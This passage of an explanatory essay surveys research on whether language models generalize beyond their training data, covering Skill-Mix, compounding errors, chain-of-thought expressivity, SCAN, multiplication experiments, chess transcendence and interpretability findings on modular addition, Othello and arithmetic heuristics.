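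In *Skill-Mix*, Yu, Kaur and colleagues (2023) turned the idea into a test and made such an estimate. They listed 101 language skills with Wikipedia entries and 100 fairly rare topics, then asked chatbots to write a few sentences on a random topic using a random set of those skills. One request was for three sentences about duelling that showed self-serving bias, a metaphor, a statistical syllogism and everyday physics. The researchers took over seven minutes on average to answer a request with four skills. In the strictest version of the test, they removed the most common skills and gave no credit for a skill that the answer mentioned by name. GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, earned full marks on 12% of requests with five skills and 8% with six, counting the best of three attempts.

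A remaining skill appears in at most about 1.44% of text on average, and a topic in 0.22%. In a corpus of 50 billion sentences, the expected number of passages with a given topic and five given skills is at most

$$0.0144^5 \times 0.0022 \times (5 \times 10^{10}) \approx 0.07.$$

At most about 7 in 100 requests could match something in the corpus, but GPT-4 succeeded on 12, so at least 5 of its successes were new combinations. For six skills, the expected number of matches is 0.001, so nearly all the successes must be new.

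The multiplication is valid only if skills occur independently. Yu and colleagues checked this for pairs but not for larger groups. Writers who use one rhetorical device probably use others, so the true figure is likely to be higher than the estimate. An underestimate by a factor of two would invalidate the five-skill result, while invalidating the six-skill result would take a factor of about eighty. GPT-4's training data are secret, so the researchers took their frequencies from a public dataset. They also used GPT-4 to do the grading. I think the six-skill result is still decent evidence that a 2023 model could produce combinations it had never seen, at least in short pieces of prose.

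The theory behind the test is weaker support than it looks, because its assumptions already contain much of its conclusion. Its main input is the observation that loss keeps falling on text held out of training, and that text is itself full of new combinations. Deployed models roughly follow scaling laws, but real passages don't draw their skills at random, and nobody has shown that mistakes on comprehension questions track the loss as closely as the theory requires. The guarantee also covers only passages from the same distribution as the training data, and all the skills must already be in that data. The next section describes experiments on composition, which include clear failures.

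### How errors accumulate

A long piece of reasoning can fail even if each part is easy. Yann LeCun, one of the three researchers behind the paper on convex hulls, has argued that this is a basic defect of models that write one token at a time. If each step goes wrong with probability $e$, and a single error spoils the result, then a chain of $n$ steps succeeds with probability

$$(1-e)^n.$$

With an error rate of 1% per step, a chain of 100 steps succeeds 37% of the time, since $0.99^{100} \approx 0.37$. A chain of 1,000 steps succeeds about four times in 100,000.

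The usual reply is that a model can notice and correct its mistakes. If it corrects 90% of them, the error rate per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, and a 100-step chain succeeds about 90% of the time. A 1,000-step chain succeeds only about 37% of the time, the same as a 100-step chain without checking, so one round of checking makes chains ten times as long feasible but doesn't stop the decline. A second check that independently catches 90% of the remaining errors allows chains to be ten times longer again. Under these assumptions, the amount of checking needed per step grows only with the logarithm of the chain's length.

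The assumption of independence is doubtful, because a model that checks its own work may miss the same mistake twice for the same reason. Checking can also introduce errors. If the check that catches 90% of errors also wrongly changes one correct step in 200, the success rate over 100 steps falls from 90% to about 55%. Proof checkers and program tests avoid much of this trouble where they exist.

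LeCun's formula also makes the doubtful assumptions that every error is fatal and that the error rate is constant. Many tokens in an answer could be different without making it wrong, and deployed reasoning models revise what they have written. The formula shows that long tasks require very low rates of uncorrected error, but it does not establish that models cannot reach such rates.

### What intermediate steps make computable

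Some problems require a model to take intermediate steps before answering, even if every extra step adds risk. Essentially all large language models are transformers, networks that pass the text through a fixed number of layers, each of which processes all the tokens in parallel. A longer input gives each layer more to do but doesn't add layers, so the number of operations the model can perform in sequence stays the same.

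If someone repeatedly swaps five cups, keeping track of them is simple: one updates the arrangement after each swap, and only 120 arrangements are possible. A procedure that reads its input in order and stores one of a fixed set of states is called a finite-state machine. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought*, Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) explain that a transformer that answers without first writing out intermediate steps cannot carry out every such procedure on inputs of unlimited length, even with ideal weights. The proof assumes that parallel circuits of a certain simple kind, with a fixed depth, cannot do everything that slightly deeper circuits can. Most complexity theorists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

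A chain of thought removes the limit because the model can write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back. Merrill and Sabharwal worked out how much a model can gain from a given number of written steps. The table's middle column leaves out constant factors.

| Written steps for an input of length $n$ | If $n$ = 1,000 | What the transformer can compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | Not every finite-state machine |
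| About $\log n$ | 10 | Little more, if anything |
| About $n$ | 1,000 | Every finite-state machine |
| About $n^2$ | 1,000,000 | Also whether one point in a network of one-way links can reach another |
| Any fixed power of $n$ | Varies | Exactly the problems that an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time |

To prove the positive results, they showed how to build a transformer that imitates a Turing machine, the standard mathematical model of a computer, one step per written token. "Polynomial time" in the last row means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. Sorting, long multiplication, solving systems of linear equations, and most algorithms people use in practice run in polynomial time.

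The transformer in this construction is idealized. Its attention gives equal weight to a chosen set of tokens and none to the rest, its numerical precision grows slowly with the length of the text, and it uses a slightly unusual form of normalization, the step that rescales numbers between layers. Kolaitis and Sengupta (2026), in *On the Expressive Power of Transformers*, note that practical models use a softer kind of attention and can read only a limited amount of text. They also warn that how a theorist models normalization can drastically change what a transformer can compute. The general conclusion doesn't seem to depend on the precision, though. According to *Encoder-Decoder Transformers* (2026), Li and colleagues proved that a chain of thought also lets transformers with finite precision and few layers solve inherently serial problems.

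A more important gap is that the theorem shows that suitable weights exist but does not show that training will find them. It refutes the claim that a next-token predictor cannot execute a general algorithm, but it does not establish whether a particular model has learned one or how much computation the model would need. *Computational Complexity as an Intuition Pump for LLM Generality* illustrates the sceptics' worry about computation with an imaginary industry that sorts lists by inserting items one at a time. The method works for any list, but the number of operations grows with the square of the length, so a million items take on the order of a trillion operations, while a better algorithm needs about 20 million.

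### Familiar steps in unfamiliar chains

If a model has learned each kind of step separately, it might still fail when it has to put them together in a new order. Liang, Yuan and Zhou (2026), in *Understanding the Out-of-Distribution Generalization of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs*, proved a limit on how badly this can go. Suppose that a problem takes $T$ steps of $k$ tokens each, and that the model has trained on every kind of step but never on the whole chain. Let $R_i$ be its average loss on step $i$ when the preceding work is correct. Then its loss on the final answer satisfies

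$$R_{\text{final}} \le \frac{Bk}{\log 2} \sum_{i=1}^{T} R_i,$$

where $B$ is the largest loss that a single token can incur.

The proof starts from the first wrong step. Everything before it is correct, so the model made that mistake in a familiar situation, and the loss on familiar steps includes it. The model always writes its most probable token, so if that token is wrong, the right one had a probability of at most one half. The loss on the right token is then at least $\log 2$, and the average loss over the step's $k$ tokens is at least $(\log 2)/k$. A low average loss on familiar steps therefore means that the model makes few such mistakes.

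The bound adds no extra penalty when the chain is new, which supports the view that familiar parts can produce new abilities. It does not contradict LeCun, because the sum still grows with the number of steps, and Liang and colleagues show that this growth is unavoidable for some tasks. The bound is also loose, because in their set-up the factor in front of the sum exceeds $2k$, which is more than 20 for steps of ten tokens.

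They tested the idea with a small language model, Qwen3-4B, which learned five operations on strings of symbols, such as reversing or rotating them. After training on single operations with written working, the model solved 92% of three-step problems but only 22% of nine-step problems. A constant error rate per step would have given about 77% on the nine-step problems, so the individual steps must have become less reliable. A likely reason is that the written working lists the operations still to do, and training on single operations never included a list of nine, so these steps were not strictly familiar. Training on three-step problems with written working raised accuracy on nine-step problems to 79%, while training on them without it gave 5%.

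Deployed models may well violate the same assumption, often in ways that are hard to spot. The theorem requires that each step's text contain everything the next step needs, and that the training data cover every kind of step. A research problem may require a step that nobody has taken before. Liang and colleagues extend the bound to unfamiliar steps by adding a term for the mismatch between training and use, but no one can compute that term for a frontier model and an open problem. Their analysis also leaves out reinforcement learning and search, which matter a great deal in current systems.

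### Rare skills

Even if combining skills costs little, a model has to learn the skills first. Michaud, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *The Quantization Model of Neural Scaling*, propose that a network's knowledge comes in discrete pieces, which it learns in order of how often they help with prediction. Suppose that the usefulness of the $j$-th most common piece is proportional to $j^{-(1+\alpha)}$. After the network has learned the first $n$ pieces, the loss that remains above the floor comes from all the others, and

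$$\sum_{j>n} j^{-(1+\alpha)} \approx \frac{n^{-\alpha}}{\alpha}.$$

This is a power law, like the curves Kaplan and colleagues measured. The model thus explains how the average loss can fall smoothly while individual abilities appear suddenly.

Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.076 gives a rough estimate of how much larger a network must be to learn rarer skills. If the number of pieces a network can hold is proportional to its number of parameters, a skill that is a tenth as common requires a network about 8.5 times as large, and one that is a thousandth as common requires a network about 600 times as large. The amount of training data also limits which skills a network can learn. A skill that takes 1,000 examples to learn and appears in one passage in a billion requires a trillion passages. At 100 tokens each, that is 100 trillion tokens, about three times what DeepSeek-V4 trained on.

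The evidence for this picture is still thin. Michaud and colleagues confirmed it on toy datasets, but for language models they found only tentative evidence that skill frequencies follow the required power law. *Neural Scaling Laws Rooted in the Data Distribution* (2024) derives such a power law from more basic assumptions, but suggests that networks learn many pieces gradually and in parallel, not one after another. In that case, a rare skill would be weak for a long time rather than absent. Developers can also make a rare skill more frequent in the data by writing or generating extra examples, provided that someone knows which skill is missing and can produce correct examples.

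### What a general agent must know

The results so far concern what a system can do with what it has learned. *General agents contain world models* (2025), by Jonathan Richens and colleagues, instead uses what a system can do to prove what it must have learned. The theorem applies to an agent in an environment with a finite number of states, where each action leads to each possible next state with a fixed probability. If the agent can achieve a wide enough range of goals that take many steps, an observer can estimate those probabilities by giving it the right goals and watching its choices.

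For instance, suppose pulling a lever opens a gate 70% of the time. An experimenter gives the agent a choice between two goals for the next 100 pulls: the gate opens more than $r$ times, or it opens at most $r$ times. The agent has to show by its first action which goal it is pursuing. A competent agent picks "more than $r$" when $r$ is 20 and "at most $r$" when $r$ is 95, and it switches somewhere near 70. The switching point gives an estimate of the probability, which becomes more accurate with longer sequences of pulls and a more competent agent. Repeating the procedure for every state and action yields a complete model of the environment. Because this model describes the effects of actions, it belongs to the second rung of Pearl's ladder.

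The theorem undermines the idea that a system could be broadly competent at long tasks using only reflexes that contain no information about how the world works. It allows such reflexes for agents that pursue only immediate goals. It also assumes that the agent sees the full state of its environment, that the rules never change, and that every state is reachable from every other. A language model that works for a company sees a small part of a changing world and is unreliable at many goals, so the theorem doesn't apply to it directly.

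The agent "contains" the model only in the sense that its behaviour determines the probabilities, which need not be stored in its weights in a readable form. The model also covers only the environment in which the agent is competent. An agent that has mastered one factory must have accurate expectations about the machines there, but these may be useless in another factory.

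## Experiments with models trained on controlled data

Even when a theorem proves that suitable weights exist, experiments are needed to find out whether training reaches them. Experiments on commercial language models are hard to interpret because developers rarely publish the trillions of tokens they train on, and a test problem that looks new may closely resemble something in that text. Researchers therefore also train small models from scratch on data they generate themselves. Because they know every example, they can hold back a whole kind of problem and be sure that it never appeared in training. They can also change one property of the data, such as the number of different words, and retrain to see the effect.

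To control the data, researchers have to write the rule behind it before they can test whether a model has learned that rule. They can use this method to study whether a model handles new combinations, solves longer problems or performs better than the examples in its training data, but they can learn much less about whether it would come up with a concept that nobody had put into the data.

### New combinations of known commands

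Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned Fodor and Pylyshyn's claim about systematicity into a test. They invented a miniature language called SCAN, whose commands translate into sequences of actions. For example, "jump around right" means turning right and then jumping, four times. Thirteen words and a small grammar produce 20,910 commands, each with one correct translation.

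They trained 180 versions of recurrent networks, which read one word at a time and update an internal state, and which were then the leading design for machine translation. When they held back a random fifth of the commands, the best version translated 99.8% of the held-back commands correctly. Training on only 4% of the commands still gave about 93% accuracy. The held-back commands did not appear in the training data, but their phrases appeared there many times, paired with other phrases.

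The next test was much closer to Fodor and Pylyshyn's argument. Anyone who knows what "run", "run twice" and "jump" mean can work out "jump twice". The networks trained on "jump" by itself and on the other verbs in all their uses, and then had to translate longer commands containing "jump". The best version translated 1.2% of them correctly. In one typical network, the internal states for "run", "look" and "walk" were similar to each other, but the state for "jump" resembled none of them, so what the network had learned about "run twice" didn't carry over to "jump twice".

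Adding longer "jump" commands to the training data gradually improved accuracy. With eight of them, the best network translated 38% of the others correctly, and with 32 it translated 88%. A learner that had the rule for "twice" would not need 32 examples of a new verb. Fodor and Pylyshyn expected association to produce this kind of gradual improvement.

The networks were inconsistent even where they did well. Those that saw "turn left" only by itself in training reached 90% accuracy on longer commands containing it, probably because the action of turning left also occurs in commands such as "walk left". But one of them translated "jump right and turn left twice" correctly and failed on "jump right and turn left", an inconsistency that would be surprising in a person.

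Generalizing to longer action sequences was a separate problem. After training on commands that take up to 22 actions, the best network got 20.8% of the commands with 24 to 48 actions right, mostly the shorter ones. When Lake and Baroni gave it the correct length of each answer, its accuracy rose to 60%, so stopping too early explained only part of the failure.

SCAN became a standard but imperfect test. In *Jump to better conclusions*, Bastings, Baroni and colleagues (2018) reversed the task, so that networks had to recover the command from the actions. They found that a good score in one direction did not guarantee a good score in the other. A review, *Linguistic generalization and compositionality in modern artificial neural networks* (2019), reports that recurrent networks scored 12.5% when the test required systematic rules, which is better than 1.2% but still a failure.

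The later success that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites came from different training. In *Human-like systematic generalization through a meta-learning neural network*, Lake and Baroni (2023) trained a standard transformer to practice composition. Each of the 100,000 training episodes gave the same eight made-up words new meanings. The network received 14 worked examples and then had to interpret new phrases. Memorizing the meaning of "dax" didn't help, because it changed in the next episode. The method of working out meanings from examples and combining them stayed the same, so the network could learn that instead.

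On SCAN's "jump" test, the same transformer got 99.27% of the commands wrong with ordinary training and 0.22% wrong with this kind of practice. On a similar task with invented words, 25 people answered correctly 80.7% of the time and the network 82.4% of the time. These scores are close partly because the researchers had mixed human-like mistakes into the training data at about the rate people made them. When the most systematic network gave its single best answer to each question, it made no mistakes.

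However, the practised network failed on all of SCAN's longer commands and on every sentence with a new structure in a second benchmark. Lake and Baroni explain that practice helps when it makes the new task resemble the practised ones. The word "jump" was new to the network, but the network had practised handling new words. Its success with "jump" refutes the idea that an ordinary network cannot combine words systematically, though the ability depended heavily on practice with that particular kind of novelty.

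### Longer calculations

In *Faith and Fate*, Dziri, Lu and colleagues (2023) used multiplication to study the question of length. On products of two three-digit numbers, ChatGPT got 55% right and GPT-4 got 59%. They then continued the training of GPT-3, an older OpenAI model, on about 1.8 million multiplication problems, which covered nearly every problem up to three digits by three digits or four digits by two. They did the same for logic puzzles about which neighbour owns which pet, and for a number puzzle in which the solver picks the largest possible sum from a list without taking two adjacent numbers. This gave them less control over the training data than training from scratch would have, because OpenAI chose GPT-3's original training text.

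GPT-3 became nearly perfect on unseen problems of the sizes it had trained on, but its accuracy collapsed on larger ones. The same happened when it was trained on step-by-step solutions. Continuing to train it on multiplication long after accuracy had levelled off, which cost $50,000 without the steps and $40,000 with them, did not improve its accuracy on larger problems.

Dziri and colleagues found that instead of the procedure, the model had learned partial patterns like the ones for sums. Some linked the last digits of the factors to the last digit of the product, and others covered the leading digits and the number of trailing zeros. The model was also more likely to answer correctly when the partial calculations in a problem had occurred often in training, but this is only a correlation, and frequent calculations may also be easier. More direct evidence comes from a run trained without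 four-digit by two-digit products. In 82.3% of the model's correct final answers to such problems, the working contained at least one mistake and so could not have produced the answer.

The paper concludes that transformers may be inherently limited at such tasks, and supports this with a version of the compounding-error argument. But the experiments show only that training this model on these examples failed, since, as the researchers acknowledge, weights that can solve all three tasks exist. The written working also grew with problem size, so on larger problems the model had to find the relevant digits in a longer text than any it had trained on.

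### What the model reads at each step

*Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tests whether the extra text is the cause. Two copies of a six-layer transformer learn to evaluate nested expressions, keeping only the last digit of each result. To evaluate "add 1 to the square of double 2", a model doubles 2 to get 4, squares it to get 16, keeps the 6, and adds 1 to get 7.

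Both copies trained on the same calculations. The first read the entire chain of thought so far, as an ordinary language model does. The second was recursive: it solved each subproblem in a new context containing only that subproblem, then passed back only the answer. With enough training examples, both were almost perfect on new expressions like those in training, but their accuracy diverged on longer calculations.

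| Length of the full working, relative to the training limit | Reads everything | Reads one subproblem at a time |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 to 1 times | 99.6% | 99.6% |
| 1 to 1.25 times | 79.0% | 99.3% |
| 1.25 to 1.5 times | 24.5% | 99.3% |
| 1.5 to 2 times | 14.2% | 99.6% |
| 3 to 5 times | 10.1% | 92.4% |
| More than 5 times | 9.7% | 76.4% |

At twice the training length, the ordinary model did no better than guessing, which would score about 10% because there are ten possible last digits. The recursive model's accuracy declined only when some subproblems became longer than those in training.

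To find out what the ordinary model relies on, Yang and colleagues planted false clues in the training data. In one version, a number from deep inside the calculation always equaled the final answer, so a model could score perfectly by copying it. When the researchers removed this match, the ordinary model still gave that number 92.7% of the time and the right answer 7.0% of the time. The recursive model, which could not read that number when it produced the answer, was right 87.3% of the time. In another version, the clue was whether the answer stood at an odd or even position in the text, and the ordinary model followed that too.

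These results complicate the argument that training will find a general rule because a rule is more compact than a list of examples. Copying a number is also a rule, and it is shorter than doing the arithmetic. Even a million more examples in which the copied number is right would not steer training away from copying. For the model to learn the arithmetic, the data must include cases where copying gives a different answer, or the model must be unable to copy.

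Blocking the shortcut worked here because someone had marked where each subproblem begins and ends. The recursive model learned to follow that division, and it may fail on kinds of subproblem that were not in its training data. The ordinary model learned to imitate only one layout of the working, and it might have done better with another. Still, the comparison explains why written steps can help so much in theory but helped so little in Dziri and colleagues' experiments: a step is easy to reuse only if it looks the same in a long calculation as in a short one.

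### Variety in the data

Researchers can rule out shortcuts by making the training data more varied, without hiding part of the text. Li and Webb (2026), in *What drives the emergence of symbolic mechanisms in large language models?*, trained models with up to 94 million parameters to continue patterns of arbitrary tokens. The model received one complete pattern and the first two items of another, and had to supply the last item. For example, the answer to "cat dog dog, sun tree" is "tree", because the pattern repeats its second word, while the answer to "cat dog cat, sun tree" is "sun".

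Accuracy alone does not show whether a model uses the abstract pattern, so Li and Webb intervened in its internal activity. They averaged the activity over many examples of each pattern and swapped one average for the other partway through a calculation. If the model then gave the answer that the other pattern requires, it was using a representation of the pattern that did not depend on the particular words.

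With a vocabulary of 100 tokens and two patterns, the answer switched only 5% of the time, even though the model solved new problems of the same kind. It switched 95% of the time with ten patterns and the same vocabulary, and nearly always with two patterns and a vocabulary of at least 500 tokens. The rate also depended on the number of different training problems, rising from near zero with 200 to 100% with 100,000.

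The larger the vocabulary, the smaller the share of possible problems the training data can cover. With 50 tokens there are about 11 million possible problems, so the 2 million in training were roughly 18% of them. With 10,000 tokens there are about $2 \times 10^{16}$, and 2 million is only about one in 10 billion. Partial knowledge of which tokens go with which answers is then much less useful.

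A further test deliberately made the shortcut available. During training, half of the tokens appeared only in the first role of a pattern and half only in the second. At test time, the two groups swapped roles. Models with a 100-token vocabulary failed this test even though they had been accurate on ordinary problems, while models with much larger vocabularies passed.

Li and Webb also removed several features of the transformer that seemed suited to abstract rules, and finally removed attention. The remaining plain network needed about twice as many training steps but reached a switching rate of 100% in all five runs. For this task, at least, variety in the data mattered more than the design of the network.

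The 2023 SCAN result fits this, since the transformer was the same with and without practice at composition. But architecture can also determine whether a network learns a task at all. In the first SCAN experiments, the simplest recurrent networks scored under 1.5% even on the random split, while recurrent networks with memory cells scored 99.8%. Yang and colleagues kept the network the same and changed only the text it could read, and it then succeeded on longer calculations where it had previously failed. Across these studies, networks succeeded on new problems when the training data, or the text they could read at each step, made the general rule the most useful thing to learn.

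### Outplaying the players in the data

Variety among the people who produce the data can also let a model outperform all of them. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained transformers with 50 million parameters on human chess games from the website Lichess. The models received only the moves as text and the result of each game, without the rules or a picture of the board. One model trained on games between players rated 1000 or lower, a weak amateur level, and others trained on games with rating limits of 1300 and 1500.

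Zhang and colleagues rated each model by running it for 300 games against a standard chess program set to three strengths. The models trained on players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached about 1500. Under the usual rating formula, a player scores about 95% against an opponent rated 500 points lower, so the first model was much stronger than the players it learned from. The model trained on players rated up to 1500 did not surpass them, which the researchers attribute to less variety in its data.

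The improvement depended on a setting called temperature, which controls how strongly a model favours its most probable move. At a temperature of 1, the model picks moves about as often as the players did. In the paper's idealized version, the model's expected score is the average of the players' expected scores, so it cannot exceed the best player's. Near zero, the model always picks the move it rates most probable, which amounts to a vote among the players.

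Voting helps when mistakes are scattered, as with the pupils' sums. Suppose that eleven judges each choose between two options, that each is right 60% of the time, and that they err independently. The majority is right if at least six of them are, which has a probability of

$$\sum_{k=6}^{11} \binom{11}{k}\, 0.6^k\, 0.4^{11-k} \approx 0.75.$$

With 101 such judges, the majority is right about 98% of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right only 60% of the time. If each judge is right only 40% of the time, the majority of eleven is right about 25% of the time.

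A good chess move needs only more votes than any other move. Suppose that 30 of 100 players would find the best move and the other 70 would scatter evenly over ten worse ones. The best move has 30 votes against seven for each of the others, so at low temperature the model plays it every time. If 40 of the players would fall into the same trap, the model falls into it every time. If none of them would think of a brilliant sacrifice, lowering the temperature doesn't help the model find it, because that only makes popular moves more likely. Zhang and colleagues claim only that the effect removes the players' varied errors, and they found that most of the gain came from a small share of positions.

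The model can only partly rely on a vote among recorded moves, because after about fifteen moves almost every game reaches a position that is not in the data. The model then has to estimate what similar players would do, which takes some generalization. A whole game can also be beyond the ability of any of the players even if no single move is. A player who gets each of twenty critical decisions right 60% of the time gets all twenty right about once in 27,000 games. A model that takes the most popular choice could get all twenty right regularly, if the popular choice is right each time. A model can exceed the people who produced its data in this way, but only as long as they make different mistakes.

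### From small models to large ones

A small model's success is stronger evidence about what networks can learn than its failure. If a small network learns a rule from examples, the claim that no such network can learn it is false. A failure shows only that one network did not learn the rule from that data with that training method. Standard networks went from nearly complete failure on SCAN's "jump" test to nearly complete success in six years. Large models also train on far more varied text, including dictionaries, textbooks and programs that define a new term and then use it. This somewhat resembles the practice that Lake and Baroni provided, so the early "jump" failures are weak evidence about large models today.

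Li and Webb found components in their small models that convert tokens into abstract roles, much like components found earlier in large language models, but the small models then applied the rule differently. Li and Webb also caution that nobody knows how the slow shift from a statistical shortcut to a rule, seen in their models trained on data with little variety, would unfold in a large model trained on mixed data in several stages.

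The problem of length appears in much larger models too. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026), in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*, studied harnesses, the software that runs a model, chooses what text it receives and carries out its commands. They used reinforcement learning to further train a pretrained model of 30 billion parameters on short versions of six tasks, such as finding details in a long conversation or labelling thousands of questions. They then tested it on versions 2 to 64 times as long.

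Without a harness, the model often did best on the short versions and improved much less on the long ones. With a recursive harness, its results on both improved together. The harness keeps the long document in a file. The model writes a program that cuts the document into pieces, sends each piece to a fresh copy of the model and combines the answers, so each copy receives a piece of manageable length however long the document is. Training on one subject also improved results on others that can be divided the same way. For example, a model trained to find texts with a similar writing style became better at finding similar mathematical problems.

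That transfer was much weaker when the new tasks had to be divided differently. On eight harder benchmarks, training on the same short tasks raised the average score of a stronger model, Qwen3.8-27B, only from 46.1 to 48.5. Claude Opus 5.5 worked out a suitable way to divide each benchmark's tasks and built practice tasks around it, and training on those raised the average to 58.5. The model therefore learned to apply methods that another system had found. The harness also requires a capable model. Before any extra training, it raised Qwen3.8-27B's average from 30.5 to 46.1 but lowered that of the weaker 30-billion-parameter model from 22.6 to 15.3.

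In one last experiment, Zhang and colleagues measured how much worse their trained model performed when it had to combine skills it already had. They chose 87 tasks that the model solved 97.5% of the time and set them in sequences of four, in which each correct answer unlocked the next task. If the tasks were no harder in sequence than alone, the model would finish about 90% of the sequences, since $0.975^4 \approx 0.90$. It finished 55%. A hint to hand the remaining tasks to a fresh copy of itself lowered this to 47%, but training on examples of doing so raised it to 77.5%.

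## What is found inside trained models

Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to work out which procedure a trained network carries out. Li and Webb, for example, could tell a shortcut from a rule, even though both gave the right answers, by swapping the internal activity of small networks. Researchers in the field have found exact algorithms in some networks, loose collections of heuristics in others, and, in a commercial language model, several procedures running at once on the same problem.

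### How researchers read a network

As a network processes text, each layer produces a long list of numbers, called activations, for every token. Some patterns in these numbers, called features, correspond to things people can name, such as "this text is in French". To look for a feature, researchers often train a probe, a small separate model that predicts the feature from the activations alone. If the probe succeeds, the activations contain information about the feature.

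A network may not use the information that a probe finds in its activations, as the review *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. *Extracting Algorithms in Pre-trained LLMs* (2026) reports such a case in OLMo-2-1B, a language model with roughly a billion parameters. The task involved hidden Markov models, which switch at random between unseen states and produce visible symbols. A probe fitted OLMo's activations well, but an experiment that changed those activations failed.

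Interventions are therefore better evidence than probes. Researchers can change or delete any feature inside a network, let the network finish its calculation, and check whether the output changes as their explanation predicts. This is like moving the needle of Pearl's barometer by hand to see whether the weather changes, rather than only reading it.

### Addition by rotation

Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe the best-understood algorithm in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*. They trained a one-layer transformer on addition modulo 113, where counting starts again at 0 after 112, so 100 + 50 gives 37. The network trained on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. Each number was an arbitrary token, so nothing in the input indicated that 51 comes after 50.

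By examining the trained weights, Nanda and colleagues found that the network adds numbers by turning them into rotations:

1. It converts each number $a$ into an angle, $2\pi k a/113$, which it stores as a sine and a cosine. The whole number $k$ sets how far each unit turns.
2. It combines the two angles using identities from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(x+y) = \cos x \cos y - \sin x \sin y$.
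3. It gives every possible answer $c$ a score of $\cos\big(2\pi k(a+b-c)/113\big)$, which reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is correct.
4. It does this for five values of $k$ and adds up the scores.

With $k = 14$, each unit turns by about 44.6 degrees. After removing full circles, 100 lands at 140 degrees and 50 at 70 degrees. Their sum is 210 degrees, the same angle as 37, the right answer. With only one value of $k$, the best wrong answer is 1/113 of a circle away and scores 0.998, just below the right answer's score of 1. The network used five values, 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. If these count equally, the right answer scores 5 and no other answer scores more than about 2.6.

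Interventions supported this explanation. When Nanda and colleagues removed the five frequencies (their term for the values of $k$), accuracy fell to the level of guessing. Removing all other frequencies slightly improved the network's performance.

The network took a long time to reach this solution. It soon answered every training pair correctly but did badly on the rest, as a learner with a table would. Its accuracy on unseen pairs climbed to nearly 100% only after about 10,000 passes through the data. Researchers call this delayed generalization grokking. The rotation circuit had been growing gradually before accuracy jumped. According to *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023), noise from the memorized answers had been hampering it. The jump came when training removed those answers.

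Weight decay, a part of training that steadily shrinks all the weights, removed the memorized answers. Without any such pressure, the network did not grok. This partly supports Gwern's argument that a compact rule eventually replaces a memorized list, but here it did so because the training method penalized large weights as well as errors. Language models are also rarely trained on the same text thousands of times, so they probably don't find most of their rules this way.

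This exact mechanism got its weights from training on examples, unlike the hand-built adder for binary numbers. But the experiment doesn't test extrapolation, because this arithmetic has no numbers above 112.

Models trained in similar ways don't always learn the same algorithm. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) cites an earlier finding that different training settings could lead to qualitatively different mechanisms for modular addition.

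Researchers can also overlook an algorithm if they look for it with the wrong mathematics. Networks that had learned modular multiplication seemed to use a much messier method until *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) showed that they turn multiplication into addition. Modulo 7, for example, 2 is $3^2$ and 6 is $3^3$, so adding the exponents gives 2 × 6 = $3^5$, which is 5. The method had looked messy because researchers analysed the networks with a tool suited to adding the original numbers, not their exponents.

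### A board inside a model of moves

Modular addition depends only on the two numbers in the input, but a model predicting legal moves in a board game would benefit from tracking a board it never sees. In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board, and each move must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a line and flip it. *Emergent World Representations* (Li, Hopkins and colleagues, 2022) trained a transformer on 20 million games of random legal moves. Each game was given as a list of squares, without the board, the rules or any indication that the squares form a grid.

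On new games, the model's top prediction was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. Li and colleagues then picked one of the four possible opening moves and trained another copy without any games that began with it, which removed a quarter of all possible games. That copy's error rate was still only 0.02%, so it can't have been relying on memorized games.

Probes could classify each square of the Othello board as empty, black or white from the activations, with an error rate as low as 1.7%, compared with about 26% for the same kind of probe on a network with random weights. These probes were small neural networks, and simpler linear probes did much worse. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) recounts that later researchers found a closely related linear representation of the board.

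Li and colleagues also edited the model's internal board by changing its activations so that one square appeared to hold a different disc. They then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the edited board. The predictions contained an average of 0.12 errors (illegal moves included or legal moves left out), compared with 2.68 without the edit. On boards that no legal game can reach, the averages were 0.06 and 2.59. No training game could have contained those boards, so the model was applying what it had learned about legal moves to positions outside its training distribution.

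The internal board is a world model in the sense that it represents the game's state, but it does so imperfectly. With 64 squares, an error rate of 1.7% means about one wrong square per board. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) further trained Othello models to output the whole board. The boards often contained mistakes but allowed exactly the same moves as the real ones. One would expect this from training that rewards only predicting moves.

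Vafa and colleagues also tested whether Othello models use the board when they learn something new. They gave boards random yes-or-no labels, trained each model on 100 examples, and checked whether it gave the same label to different sequences of moves that lead to the same board. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0 is uninformative, the transformer scored 0.70, and an identical network with no Othello training scored 0.71. So although the transformer's board was good enough for predicting moves, it gave no advantage on this task. Othello training did improve the score for the four other network designs they tried.

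### Arithmetic from many partial rules

*Arithmetic Without Algorithms*, by Yaniv Nikankin and his co-authors, cites other researchers' finding that the Othello model predicts legal moves using many heuristics. The paper reports a similar result for four language models doing arithmetic without writing out intermediate steps. It focuses mainly on Llama3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters from Meta.

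One example is 226 − 68, which is 158. A neuron in the model's 24th layer becomes active when the result of a subtraction is between 150 and 180, and it slightly raises the scores of all numbers in that range. Other neurons respond to other patterns, such as an even first number.

A simplified case shows how such rules can combine. Suppose that one neuron adds a point to every number from 150 to 180, another to every number from 140 to 165, and a third to every number ending in 8. Only 158 gets three points, so the model gives 158, which is the correct answer. In the real model, each neuron's contribution is small, and correct answers depend on many neurons.

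About 200 neurons in each of the model's later layers were enough to account for most of its arithmetic, and Nikankin and colleagues matched 91% of them to a recognizable heuristic. Switching off all the neurons for one heuristic lowered the model's accuracy on the problems that heuristic covers from 95% by an average of 29 percentage points. Accuracy didn't fall to zero because the other heuristics still made the right answer more likely.

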